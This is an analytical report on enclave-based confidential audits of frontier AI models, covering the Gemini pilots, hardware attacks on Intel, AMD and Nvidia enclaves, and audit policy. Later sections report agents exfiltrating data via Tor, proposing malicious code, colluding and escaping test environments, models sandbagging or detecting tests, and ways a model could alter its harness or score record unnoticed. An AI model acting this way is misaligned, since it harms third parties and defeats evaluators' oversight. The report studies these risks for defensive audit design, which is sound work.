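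Nearly everything known about the pilots comes from the organisations that ran them. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. They include Trask, who also lists OpenMined, which supplied PySyft, the software that stood between Google and the evaluators. PySyft is open source, so AVERI didn't have to trust its makers blindly, but an independent account would still be useful. According to MINT Research, Brundage, who leads AVERI, has said that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses money from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

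### Is "double-blind" the right name?

The partners call the method "double-blind evaluation", but the name is debatable because neither side was blind in the medical sense. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug or a placebo, so their expectations are kept from influencing the result. In the Gemini pilots, neither side could see the other's confidential material, but AVERI's graders knew which company's model had written the answers, and Google knew that a test was taking place and who was running it.

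The pilots did not guard against biased grading or against model owners preparing for a test, though readers who take "double-blind" in its usual sense could believe they did. Graders who expect a certain company's models to behave badly may judge a borderline answer more harshly. An evaluator could prevent this by mixing answers from several models and removing the names before grading. A model owner who knows about a test can prepare for it, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests. An enclave cannot easily keep a test secret from the owner, because the owner must approve it before it runs.

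In defence of the name, other fields already use it in different ways. In academic peer review, it means that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Trask and colleagues also define their version clearly, as keeping the evaluator's prompts and the owner's weights and code confidential.

Even by that definition, the pilots count as double-blind only if the evaluator accepts Google's attestation. A stricter evaluator would require that Google be unable to read the prompts, which the pilots did not ensure. Trask and colleagues also use the phrase "mutual secrecy", which describes the aim more precisely and doesn't suggest that anyone concealed the model's identity from the graders.

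## What could still leak or be faked?

A test inside an enclave can fail in three ways: the weights leak, the questions leak, or the result is false. Five kinds of participant could each cause at least one of these failures, and different organisations filled those roles in the four demonstrations.

| Party | What it could compromise | AIGovTool (2023) | 2024 trial | Cambridge prototype (2025) | Gemini pilots (2026) |
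|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Weights, questions and result | Intel | AMD and Nvidia | Amazon | Intel and Nvidia |
| Host | All three, if it can defeat the enclave | The borrower | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Model owner | Questions and result | The custodian | Anthropic, with GPT-2 | The researchers, with Llama | Google |
| Evaluator | Weights and result | None | UK AI Safety Institute | The researchers, with public benchmarks | AVERI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
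| Authors of the shared software | All three | Mithril Security | OpenMined | The researchers | OpenMined and Google |

In the 2024 trial and the Cambridge prototype, the host had little to gain from the weights, the questions or the score. AIGovTool's borrower and Google were less neutral hosts.

### The chip maker

A chip maker that signed false attestations could expose the model weights and test questions and certify any score. No chip maker has an obvious reason to do this just for an AI test. A mistake is more likely, and outsiders would have difficulty finding it.

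*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines the protection on Nvidia's H100, the GPU used in both the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilots. Nvidia publishes only general descriptions of the system and keeps most of its code closed, so the researchers inferred much of the design from patents and from watching the software run. With the protection switched on, 1,042 of the chip's control fields, or 0.02% of the total, still returned values to the host. The researchers could not establish what these fields do and called on Nvidia to explain them.

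The researchers also found that the host could see some information about the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, though not its encrypted contents. They reached no conclusion about the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while its successor, the B100, encrypts it. Gu and colleagues think this memory would be difficult to read directly and that an attempt would probably ruin the chip. A greater concern is that a GPU enclave depends on an enclave on the main processor, which holds the data first and configures the GPU. If the Intel or AMD enclave fails, Nvidia's provides very little protection.

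### A host that can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers announced that they had broken the current server enclaves of both Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could do the same with less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attack disproved the assumption that encrypted memory reveals nothing useful to someone who can reach the hardware. The attacker needs physical access and, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of the operating system, and a host has both.

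The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, a host can produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs outside any enclave. In an AI test, a host with this ability could read the weights and the questions, run any model it chose and certify the score. It would need to break into only one machine, because the stolen key can sign reports for others.

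Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats these attacks as out of scope and rules out a fix. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

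AMD sometimes patches flaws that fall outside its commitments. In December 2025 it patched another flaw that requires physical access, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Buyers should still ignore the claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which RAND repeats from Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, because it is wrong for these chips.

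Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for most cloud customers. A cloud company guards its buildings, has little use for any one customer's data, and would lose a lot of business if it were caught stealing. The enclave therefore only has to stop intruders and rogue administrators who attack through software.

This arrangement fails when the host wants what is in the enclave or cares about the result. AIGovTool's borrower might want to keep the model after the lease ends. Mithril ran its demonstration on a third-generation Intel Xeon, and Intel lists two earlier physical attacks that applied to that generation. In the Gemini pilots, the guards at the data centre worked for the company whose model was under test, and an owner in that position could tamper with the machine in private for as long as it liked.

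### A host that uses only software

Several attacks reported in the same period required no physical access. These are more embarrassing for the vendors, because they sell enclaves as protection against a malicious host's software.

Google and Intel jointly reviewed version 1.5 of TDX, the Intel technology that the Gemini pilots used. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that let a host take over an enclave completely and four that leaked memory from the Intel software that supervises the enclaves. The flaws broke the assumption that this software keeps the host out. The software had grown by nearly 35,000 lines of code since version 1.0, mostly to support new features. Intel fixed all five flaws, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

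AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology in the 2024 trial, failed twice in a similar way. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) each forged attestations with software alone. SEV-SNP assumes that AMD's security processor stays reliable when the host has tampered with the machine's configuration, and both attacks broke that assumption. AMD acknowledged both flaws. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware that fixes the first, and the company issued an advisory for the second.

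The finding most relevant to AI tests is a side-channel attack that needs only software. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran language models in TDX enclaves and reconstructed users' prompts from the host without decrypting anything. The reconstructed text averaged 91.5% similarity to the original with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Google's Gemma 3. Encrypting a program's memory can therefore fail to hide what the program is working on. A protected GPU doesn't prevent this leak, which happens on the main processor.

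An evaluator's questions are prompts, so a host that could recover them would learn most of a secret test. The attack on prompts does not falsify the score or reveal the weights. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the fix to developers of the software inside the enclave, who can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidelines. An earlier study, *TDXploit*, had already found ways around the defences Intel built into TDX to make side-channel attacks harder.

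Hornetz and colleagues warned Google, Anthropic and other companies about this kind of leak in November 2025, about eight months before the first Gemini pilot. Several of the researchers work for Google. Trask and colleagues do not mention whether the pilots' software included a protection against such leaks. Google wrote that software and ran the machine from which someone could have exploited a missing protection.

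None of these findings concerns Amazon's Nitro, which the Cambridge researchers used. But Amazon both makes and operates the hardware, so this does little to reassure anyone who distrusts the host.

### The model owner and the shared software

A model owner who doesn't run the machine has fewer ways to cheat, but its code can still read the test questions inside the enclave. Even without a network connection, that code can leak information through anything the owner later sees, including the model's answers and, if the owner can watch the machine, how long each answer takes. The owner can also fake the result by submitting an unusually cautious model.

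An accidental flaw in PySyft, the shared software, could compromise everything. Attestation would not reveal it, because the flawed program is the one that both sides agreed to run. A malicious update is easier to catch, since both sides would have to accept the new version.

### How much can a result carry?

An evaluator can make a result false by writing an unfair test or misreporting answers that it grades outside the enclave. It could also try to steal the weights by having its scoring program hide them in the result. The size of the result limits how much it could steal this way.

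Suppose the enclave holds a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 128 \text{ billion bits}$$

If the enclave releases only a grade on a five-step scale, the evaluator learns at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. If it instead releases 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, from a vocabulary of $2^{18}$ tokens, each token can carry up to 18 bits:

$$1{,}000 \times 300 \times 18 = 5.4 \text{ million bits}$$

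| Result | Most it can carry | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-step grade | 2.3 bits | The answers to two yes-or-no questions about the model | A single arbitrary 16-bit weight |
| 1,000 full answers | 5.4 million bits | A hidden system prompt, an encryption key or about 337,000 weights | More than about 0.004% of the weights |

These are upper limits for a program designed to smuggle data, and an honest program's answers would reveal far less about the weights. Repeating the test raises the limit. A hundred grades could carry 232 bits, enough for a typical encryption key, but carrying the whole model would take about 55 billion grades. If each test released full answers, leaking the model would take almost 24,000 tests, which an owner would presumably notice.

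The same answers offer much less protection to the evaluator. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each contains at most 1.8 million bits, and the model owner's code could hide more than that in the answers. The entire test could therefore leak, but only if the owner can read the answers. The Gemini pilots prevented this by encrypting the answers so that only AVERI could read them.

The limit on stealing weights also disappears if the evaluator asks for more than text. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some evaluations use these probabilities. Releasing all of them at 16 bits each for the same 1,000 answers would take about 1.26 trillion bits, almost ten times the size of the model.

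The number of bits leaked doesn't measure their commercial value. A competitor might learn more from a thousand well-chosen answers than from 337,000 arbitrary weights. Schnabl and colleagues release a single overall result from their audit, but they concede that someone could still extract parts of a model by prompting it once the public has access.

### Would two vendors be safer than one?

Given so many flaws in individual products, an evaluator might want to run the same test on enclaves from two vendors and accept the result only if both agree. Suppose each enclave has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent. A false result then requires both to fail, but a secret leaks if either one does:

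$$P(\text{false result}) = 0.05^2 = 0.25\% \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

With a single enclave, the risk of a false result and the risk of a leak would each be 5%. Adding a second enclave makes a false result 20 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a leak. If the questions and weights are public, there is nothing to leak, so the second enclave has almost no downside. It looks much less worthwhile when the model is secret, because a later test can correct a false score but can't undo the theft of the weights.

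Independence is also an optimistic assumption. Intel and AMD had made the same design choice in their memory encryption, and Chuang and colleagues' attack worked against both. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a single flaw breaks both enclaves, and each still has a 5% chance of failing overall. The risk of a false result rises from 0.25% to about 2.1%, while the risk of a leak falls slightly, to 7.9%. The failures are even less independent if one host with a stake in the result operates both machines.

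The evaluator can reduce its exposure by sending only a tenth of the questions to the second enclave. A leak there would spoil only that tenth, but the smaller sample would be a weaker check on the score. The model owner can't send only part of the model, because the second enclave needs all the weights to answer even one question.

### What the defences cost

An independent host would protect the evaluator most, but the model owner would have to put its weights in another company's building, where a physical attack would threaten the weights instead of the questions. Alternatively, the owner could keep the machine in a locked cage that the evaluator has inspected and sealed. That would take staff, travel and a dedicated machine, and none of the four demonstrations tried it.

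Requiring minimum firmware versions is much easier. The attestation lists the versions a machine is running, and Trask and colleagues explain that the chip ties these to its signing key, so an outdated machine cannot report newer versions. An evaluator can therefore refuse any machine that lacks the latest fixes. For the flaws described in Google's review, the minimum is version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 of Intel's supervising software, depending on the processor. The evaluator has to follow security bulletins and may have to wait while the host updates its machines.

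Requiring a minimum version protects only against flaws that the vendor has fixed and disclosed. Schlüter and colleagues reported their findings to AMD in August 2025, but AMD didn't publish the required versions until April 2026. Evaluators therefore had no published minimum to require for eight months. Updates also don't stop TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine.

Evaluators can also check the chip maker's signature themselves, which takes some expertise but no new hardware. Swidowski and colleagues write that customers may delegate the checking to a service, including Google's, but "must ultimately own that decision".

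Since TEE.fail, some operators of blockchain services have begun checking that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend both. For an AI audit, a location check would be useless if the model owner also owned the data centre, because the owner could tamper with the machine there and it would still pass. A list of approved processors would work better, but somebody would have to inspect the machines and keep the list current, and the evaluator could no longer rent whatever the cloud company had available.

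Closing side channels requires the model owner to change its software. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the part of Llama 3.2's software that leaked the prompts and found the loss of speed acceptable. An evaluator would need to confirm that the owner had made a similar change, which is hard when the code is secret. An evaluator who can't confirm it could use each set of questions only once. That would protect future tests even if the hardware can't be trusted, but it means paying experts to write a new test every time.

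## Can the method handle frontier models and harder tests?

None of the four demonstrations needed more than one GPU, and those that tested a language model only sent it prompts and recorded its answers. The largest current models run across many GPUs. Some of the most informative tests also go beyond prompts, for example by giving the model tools or training it further.

### Fitting a large model into an enclave

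The H100 in the Gemini pilots has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so they need at least 13 H100s, or 25 at two bytes per parameter. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the real number is higher.

Newer cards reduce the problem. Nvidia's B200 has 183 GB of usable memory with the protection switched on, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A machine with eight of them has 1,464 GB, enough for the one-byte version of the trillion-parameter model but not the two-byte version. Google's cloud, where the Gemini pilots ran, offers less memory. It supports confidential H100s only on a machine type with a single GPU, according to Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on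 NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

When a model is split across several cards, the cards exchange intermediate results at every step. Inside a B200 machine, the hardware encrypts this traffic, which travels over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The evaluator must also check a separate attestation for each GPU, because one unprotected card would expose part of the weights and the text passing through it. A model on 25 H100s would occupy four eight-card machines, so the evaluator would need 25 GPU reports, four reports from the main processors, and proof that these parts are connected to one another and not to an impostor device.

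The connection between machines is currently the weakest part of the technology. Large clusters normally let a network card read a GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's protected mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its main processor, across the network to the second processor, then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of this detour. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to eventually remove the detour by bringing network cards inside the enclave, but their system did not yet support it. This fits the view in *AViD Workshop 2026* that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

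Encrypting the links also leaves the timing and size of messages visible. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If those parts sit on different cards, the traffic pattern depends on the text, and someone recording it might learn about the questions or the model's design. To prevent such leaks, Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode. This hinders software on the machine but can't stop a host from watching its own network cables. Asad and Grunseid studied only speed and assumed the security worked, so how much the traffic reveals is still unknown.

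All of this concerns Nvidia's chips. Some frontier models run on other hardware, such as Google's TPUs, so their owners would have to adapt the models or wait for equivalent protection.

### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues put the overhead of a GPU enclave at less than 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia. Wang and colleagues, at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, measured a much higher overhead on the same type of Google Cloud machine as the Gemini pilots used. Inside the enclave, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced 15% fewer tokens per second, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 17% fewer. (The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) The first token took 22% longer to arrive from the Mistral model and 28% longer from the Qwen model.

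Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest why results vary so much. They found that the arithmetic on the GPU was hardly any slower in an enclave. The delay came mostly from communication. Each time the main processor gives the GPU an instruction, the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, popular server software issued about 185 instructions for every step of text generation:

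$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

The whole step took 4.5 milliseconds without the enclave and about 50% longer with it. The fix is to record the instructions for a step once and submit them to the GPU as a single package. Standard server software also waits for each new token to travel back to the main processor, and a further modification avoids this delay.

| Set-up | Model | Throughput lost |
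|---|---|---|
| One H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 15% |
| One H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen, 30 billion | 17% |
| One B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| One B200, modified software (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen, 72 billion | About 1% |
| Four B200s, modified software (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax, 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, modified software (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax, 229 billion | About 3% |

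Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, though it also published the unfavorable ones. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the slowdown they measured, so it isn't clear how much of it would be removed by better software. Nobody has published the overhead for Google's own model server.

The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, the MiniMax model lost about 1% of its speed when it wrote 2,048 tokens per answer, but 14% when it wrote 256. The cards exchange much more data to read a prompt than to write each token, so the model would probably lose even more speed on a benchmark with long questions and one-word answers.

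### Is human coordination now the main bottleneck?

Even the worst of these slowdowns would be tolerable in an audit. With a 39% loss of speed, a ten-hour test would take about 16 hours. That loss would make a chatbot uneconomical, but it would hardly matter for a test that a company undergoes a few times a year.

Trask and colleagues are therefore probably right that the enclave's overhead is no longer the main obstacle for a model that fits on one machine. Their evidence was weak, since it came from the tiny 2024 trial and Nvidia's figure. The newer measurements support their conclusion, although they contradict Nvidia's figure.

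Long tests need a lot of computing with or without an enclave. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a test of AI agents doing AI research that generated almost 13 million tokens. The eight-card enclave in Asad and Grunseid's study produced about 2,500 tokens per second when it handled 32 requests at once, so it could generate that many tokens in under an hour and a half. An agent working alone would get about 177 tokens per second and need 20 hours, and the enclave's protection would account for very little of the time in either case.

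The claim is less convincing as a full account of the obstacles. If a model takes up several terabytes, there may be no enclave to run it in, even if lawyers and code reviewers agree on every detail. Rewriting Gemini's software so that AVERI could check all of it was also an engineering problem, and the partners gave up on it.

Four people who signed the 2026 paper had taken a more cautious position in January. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance and describe the top two as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They call for research to make those levels feasible and cost-effective. The levels cover a company's whole conduct, including its security and internal use of AI, so the judgment isn't only about enclaves. Still, it suggests that much technical work remains besides the paperwork.

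### Agents that write their own programs

In a test with prompts and answers, both sides can approve the code before it runs. An agent, which is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line, writes new programs during the test that nobody can approve in advance. An allow-list that bans network and file operations would block much of what the test is meant to measure.

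The enclave would need to keep the agent's programs separate from the model weights and the evaluator's scoring code. One possibility is to run the programs in a second enclave that never holds the weights or scoring code, with a narrow channel for commands and results. A test of hacking skills also needs computers to attack. These would have to be inside the protected area, because a host that could watch the attack would learn what the test was. Engineers know how to build these additions, but each one enlarges the trusted computing base and could contain a flaw.

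Secrecy is much harder to maintain when an agent has internet access. Encryption can hide a web request from the host, but the website still receives it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that an agent could put sensitive information into its requests to outside services, either because of its own reasoning or because someone planted malicious instructions in material it reads. In an audit, that information might be the evaluator's confidential task.

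The evaluator could instead give the agent a stored copy of part of the web. This would work for many tasks, but it would make the test less realistic, and the agent might detect that. In AISI's experiment, an agent correctly inferred that it was in a test environment, based on how it was deployed and the information it had about the institute's work. An agent that detects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

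### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators want to study what happens inside a model as it answers. They may train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity to see how the answers change. Trask and colleagues list both among the tests for which evaluators need direct access to the weights. An enclave could in principle substitute for that access, but the published accounts of the Gemini pilots do not describe any such test.

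The main difficulty is the amount of data. The Llama model in the Cambridge prototype has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Stored in two bytes each, they come to

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A thousand 300-token answers would produce about 79 GB of internal activity, almost five times the size of the model. An owner who wants to protect the weights can't release all of that data, so the analysis would have to happen inside the enclave, which would release only a conclusion, such as how often the probe detected deception.

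The evaluator's code would then work directly on the owner's most valuable data, so the owner would have good reason to insist on reading the code. Researchers doing this kind of work also look at one result before deciding what to examine next, and each new program would need another approval. The tests might be slower too, because the modified software gets its speed by running a whole step without interruption. Stopping at every layer to copy out the model's activity would probably bring back many of the delays.

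### Training the model to reveal hidden abilities

A model may have dangerous abilities that its ordinary answers don't show, because safety training suppressed them or because the model is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can look for these abilities by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task being tested.

Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine also has to store the corrections it is calculating. For a trillion parameters that is 16,000 GB, which would take 88 B200s. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, which is often enough. The enclave again slows the work only moderately. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer in the usual 16-bit format, and 24%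 longer in an 8-bit one.

The two sides' secrets are harder to keep apart when a test involves training the model on the evaluator's examples. The owner has to supply software for training the model as well as for running it. The new weights then contain the owner's model and traces of the evaluator's examples, so the enclave should delete them at the end without giving either side a copy. The attestation must also link the altered model to the original, as the Cambridge protocol does for a quantized copy. Otherwise the owner could argue that an alarming result came from a different model.

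Evaluators usually try several ways of training a model and compare the results, which means loading one version after another. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential computing, mainly because the enclave has to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loads.

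### Grading by people

Grading outside the enclave, as AVERI's staff did, is harder with agents because their work is much longer and more difficult to judge than Gemini's answers. Pilditch and colleagues write that the transcripts can run to hundreds of pages. Their software uses AI models to label what the agents were doing and lets human reviewers trace each label back to the transcript. In the AI research test, it showed a pattern that a single score could have missed. The agents had concentrated on operational work and writing up, with little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses.

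If only the evaluator can read the transcript, the model owner can't check it for stolen material, but letting the owner read it first would reveal the test. At up to 18 bits per token, 13 million tokens could carry about 29 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of a trillion-parameter model, but it could easily hold the owner's confidential code for running the model.

An AI grader inside the enclave could release only its verdicts, but it would use memory and nobody could check its work against the transcript. As a compromise, reviewers might be allowed to see a random sample of passages. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive information to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. That could work well for graders, but it relies on contracts and trust, which the enclave was meant to make less important.

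### Watching a sealed run

A 2026 incident at the UK institute showed the risk of not watching agents closely enough. AISI reports that on 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, one agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and other agents found them and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI, whose models were involved, writes that the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

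AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its tests.

Tighter internet control suits an enclave, which should let out as little data as possible. Live monitoring is harder because an enclave is meant to hide the agent's activity from the host. The host could still notice that a sealed machine was sending data through Tor and switch it off, but it could not have read the agent's activity and discovered the malicious code.

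The evaluator seems best placed to monitor the run, because it already knows the test. The enclave could send it an encrypted copy of the transcript as the run proceeds. The model owner would have to accept a constant stream of output it couldn't inspect, while its model might be attacking strangers' computers. The evaluator would also need a way to stop the run, but in the procedure for the Gemini pilots, only the party that started the enclave can switch it off.

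A monitoring program inside the enclave could reveal less by sending out only alarms. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that monitoring may not require a choice between verifiability and privacy. An enclave can prove which monitoring software is running while keeping private what that software reads. The approach is promising for behaviour that the software's developers foresaw. But the UK institute's agents were more persistent than its staff had expected, and people had to work out what one of them had done. After an alarm, someone would still have to read part of the transcript. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on who would read it and how much they could see, because there would be no time to negotiate during an incident.

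### Would the enclave stop a model that tampered with its test?

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of very advanced models safer. They write that if a model tried to change its weights, sandbox or harness (the software that runs the test), the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would "immediately come to a halt".

Standard attestation does not detect changes made to software in memory after it loads, because the enclave measures software only during loading. A new attestation would repeat the original measurement. A model that gained administrator access could therefore change the harness without triggering a halt.

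Engineers could build an enclave that comes closer to the description. They could put the harness on read-only storage that rejects any altered file, and add a program that repeatedly hashes the harness in memory and shuts the machine down if anything has changed. That program would have to be out of the model's reach, because a model that could break out of its sandbox to alter the harness might also be able to disable the program.

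Hashes also can't cover files that are supposed to change. An agent has to save its work and the harness has to record results, so a model that edited the record of its own score might not alter any program. A hash wouldn't have caught what happened at the UK institute either, because the agents there misused internet access that the institute had given them, which requires no change to the weights, the sandbox or the harness.

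## What would an audit regime need besides a working enclave?

An enclave protects a test from the moment both sides upload their secrets until the result comes out. An audit begins earlier, when somebody decides that a company must submit a model, and ends later, when somebody acts on the result. The four demonstrations could mostly skip these stages because everyone involved wanted the technology to work. A regulator would have to deal with companies that would rather avoid a test.

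### A duty to submit a model

Nobody had to take part in any of the demonstrations, and Google could have refused without penalty.

Leading AI companies in the United States are still largely in that position. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before its auditor has seen a model.

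*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that California's binding law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws don't seem to require outside tests. Anthropic writes in its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that regularly engaging independent evaluators would go further than California and New York require. Even then, the evaluators would mainly review the company's own tests and risk reports, which takes no secret questions and so no enclave.

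According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that President Trump's executive order on AI should require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In November, he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. The last two principles would limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the whole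 industry advances.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

Neither the White House's list of commitments nor Stanton's account of Amodei's principles mentions enclaves. Lawmakers can reasonably leave the method open, but a company required to submit its model could then comply by offering an API and reading the test questions as they arrive. A useful law would at least have to specify whether the evaluator may keep the test secret from the company.

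The US government has taken one step towards such methods through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which signed a research agreement on confidential testing with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, gives examples that measure AI's effect on the workforce and on productivity, which is quite different from testing for dangerous abilities. The announcement includes no timetable and mentions neither an AI company nor enclaves. It is unclear what the agreement has produced so far. The Gemini pilots ran on PySyft a few months later, but CAISI was not one of the evaluators.

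### Choosing the model and its settings

A company that must submit a model will prefer to submit a well-behaved one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, lists what the institute needs to find out how dangerous a model could be. Besides the version that customers will use, the institute wants a "helpful only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off the safeguards and fine-tune the model. Otherwise, when the model refuses a request, the evaluator learns little about whether it knows the answer.

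An enclave could make companies more willing to provide versions of their models that refuse nothing. If stolen, such a version would be far more useful to a criminal than the commercial model, so the owner has more reason to protect it. None of the demonstrations tested one, and their published accounts do not describe an outside evaluator choosing the model or its settings.

An audit regime would also need to test models before the final version. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the London evaluator Apollo Research explains that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved shortly before release. Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, because the problem arose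 much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally for some time before releasing them.

An evaluator could ask to choose among earlier checkpoints, but would need to know that the company had not altered the chosen one. The company could make a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint by publishing its hash when saving it. When the evaluator later picks a checkpoint, the enclave would check that the file it receives matches the published hash. This would catch substitutions, but would not reveal a checkpoint that the company never recorded.

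Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. The Cambridge link between an audited model and a deployed one could enforce part of this requirement.

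### A test that measures the right thing

An attestation can prove that a particular model refused 97% of a particular set of requests, but not that the model is safe. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming about a system, what the test measured, and what evidence connects the two.

Suppose the claim is that criminals can't get help from the model. The test put each request to the model once, but a criminal can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

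$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker would learn from each refusal, so the true number could be much higher or lower. The 97% figure is accurate but supports a much weaker claim, about careless users who ask once.

The choice of subjects can mislead in the same way. The UK institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one is weak evidence about the others. More generally, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) finds validity problems in commonly used benchmarks. Relying heavily on any single number is also risky. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the warning that a metric stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. Hiding the questions in an enclave slows this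 but doesn't prevent it.

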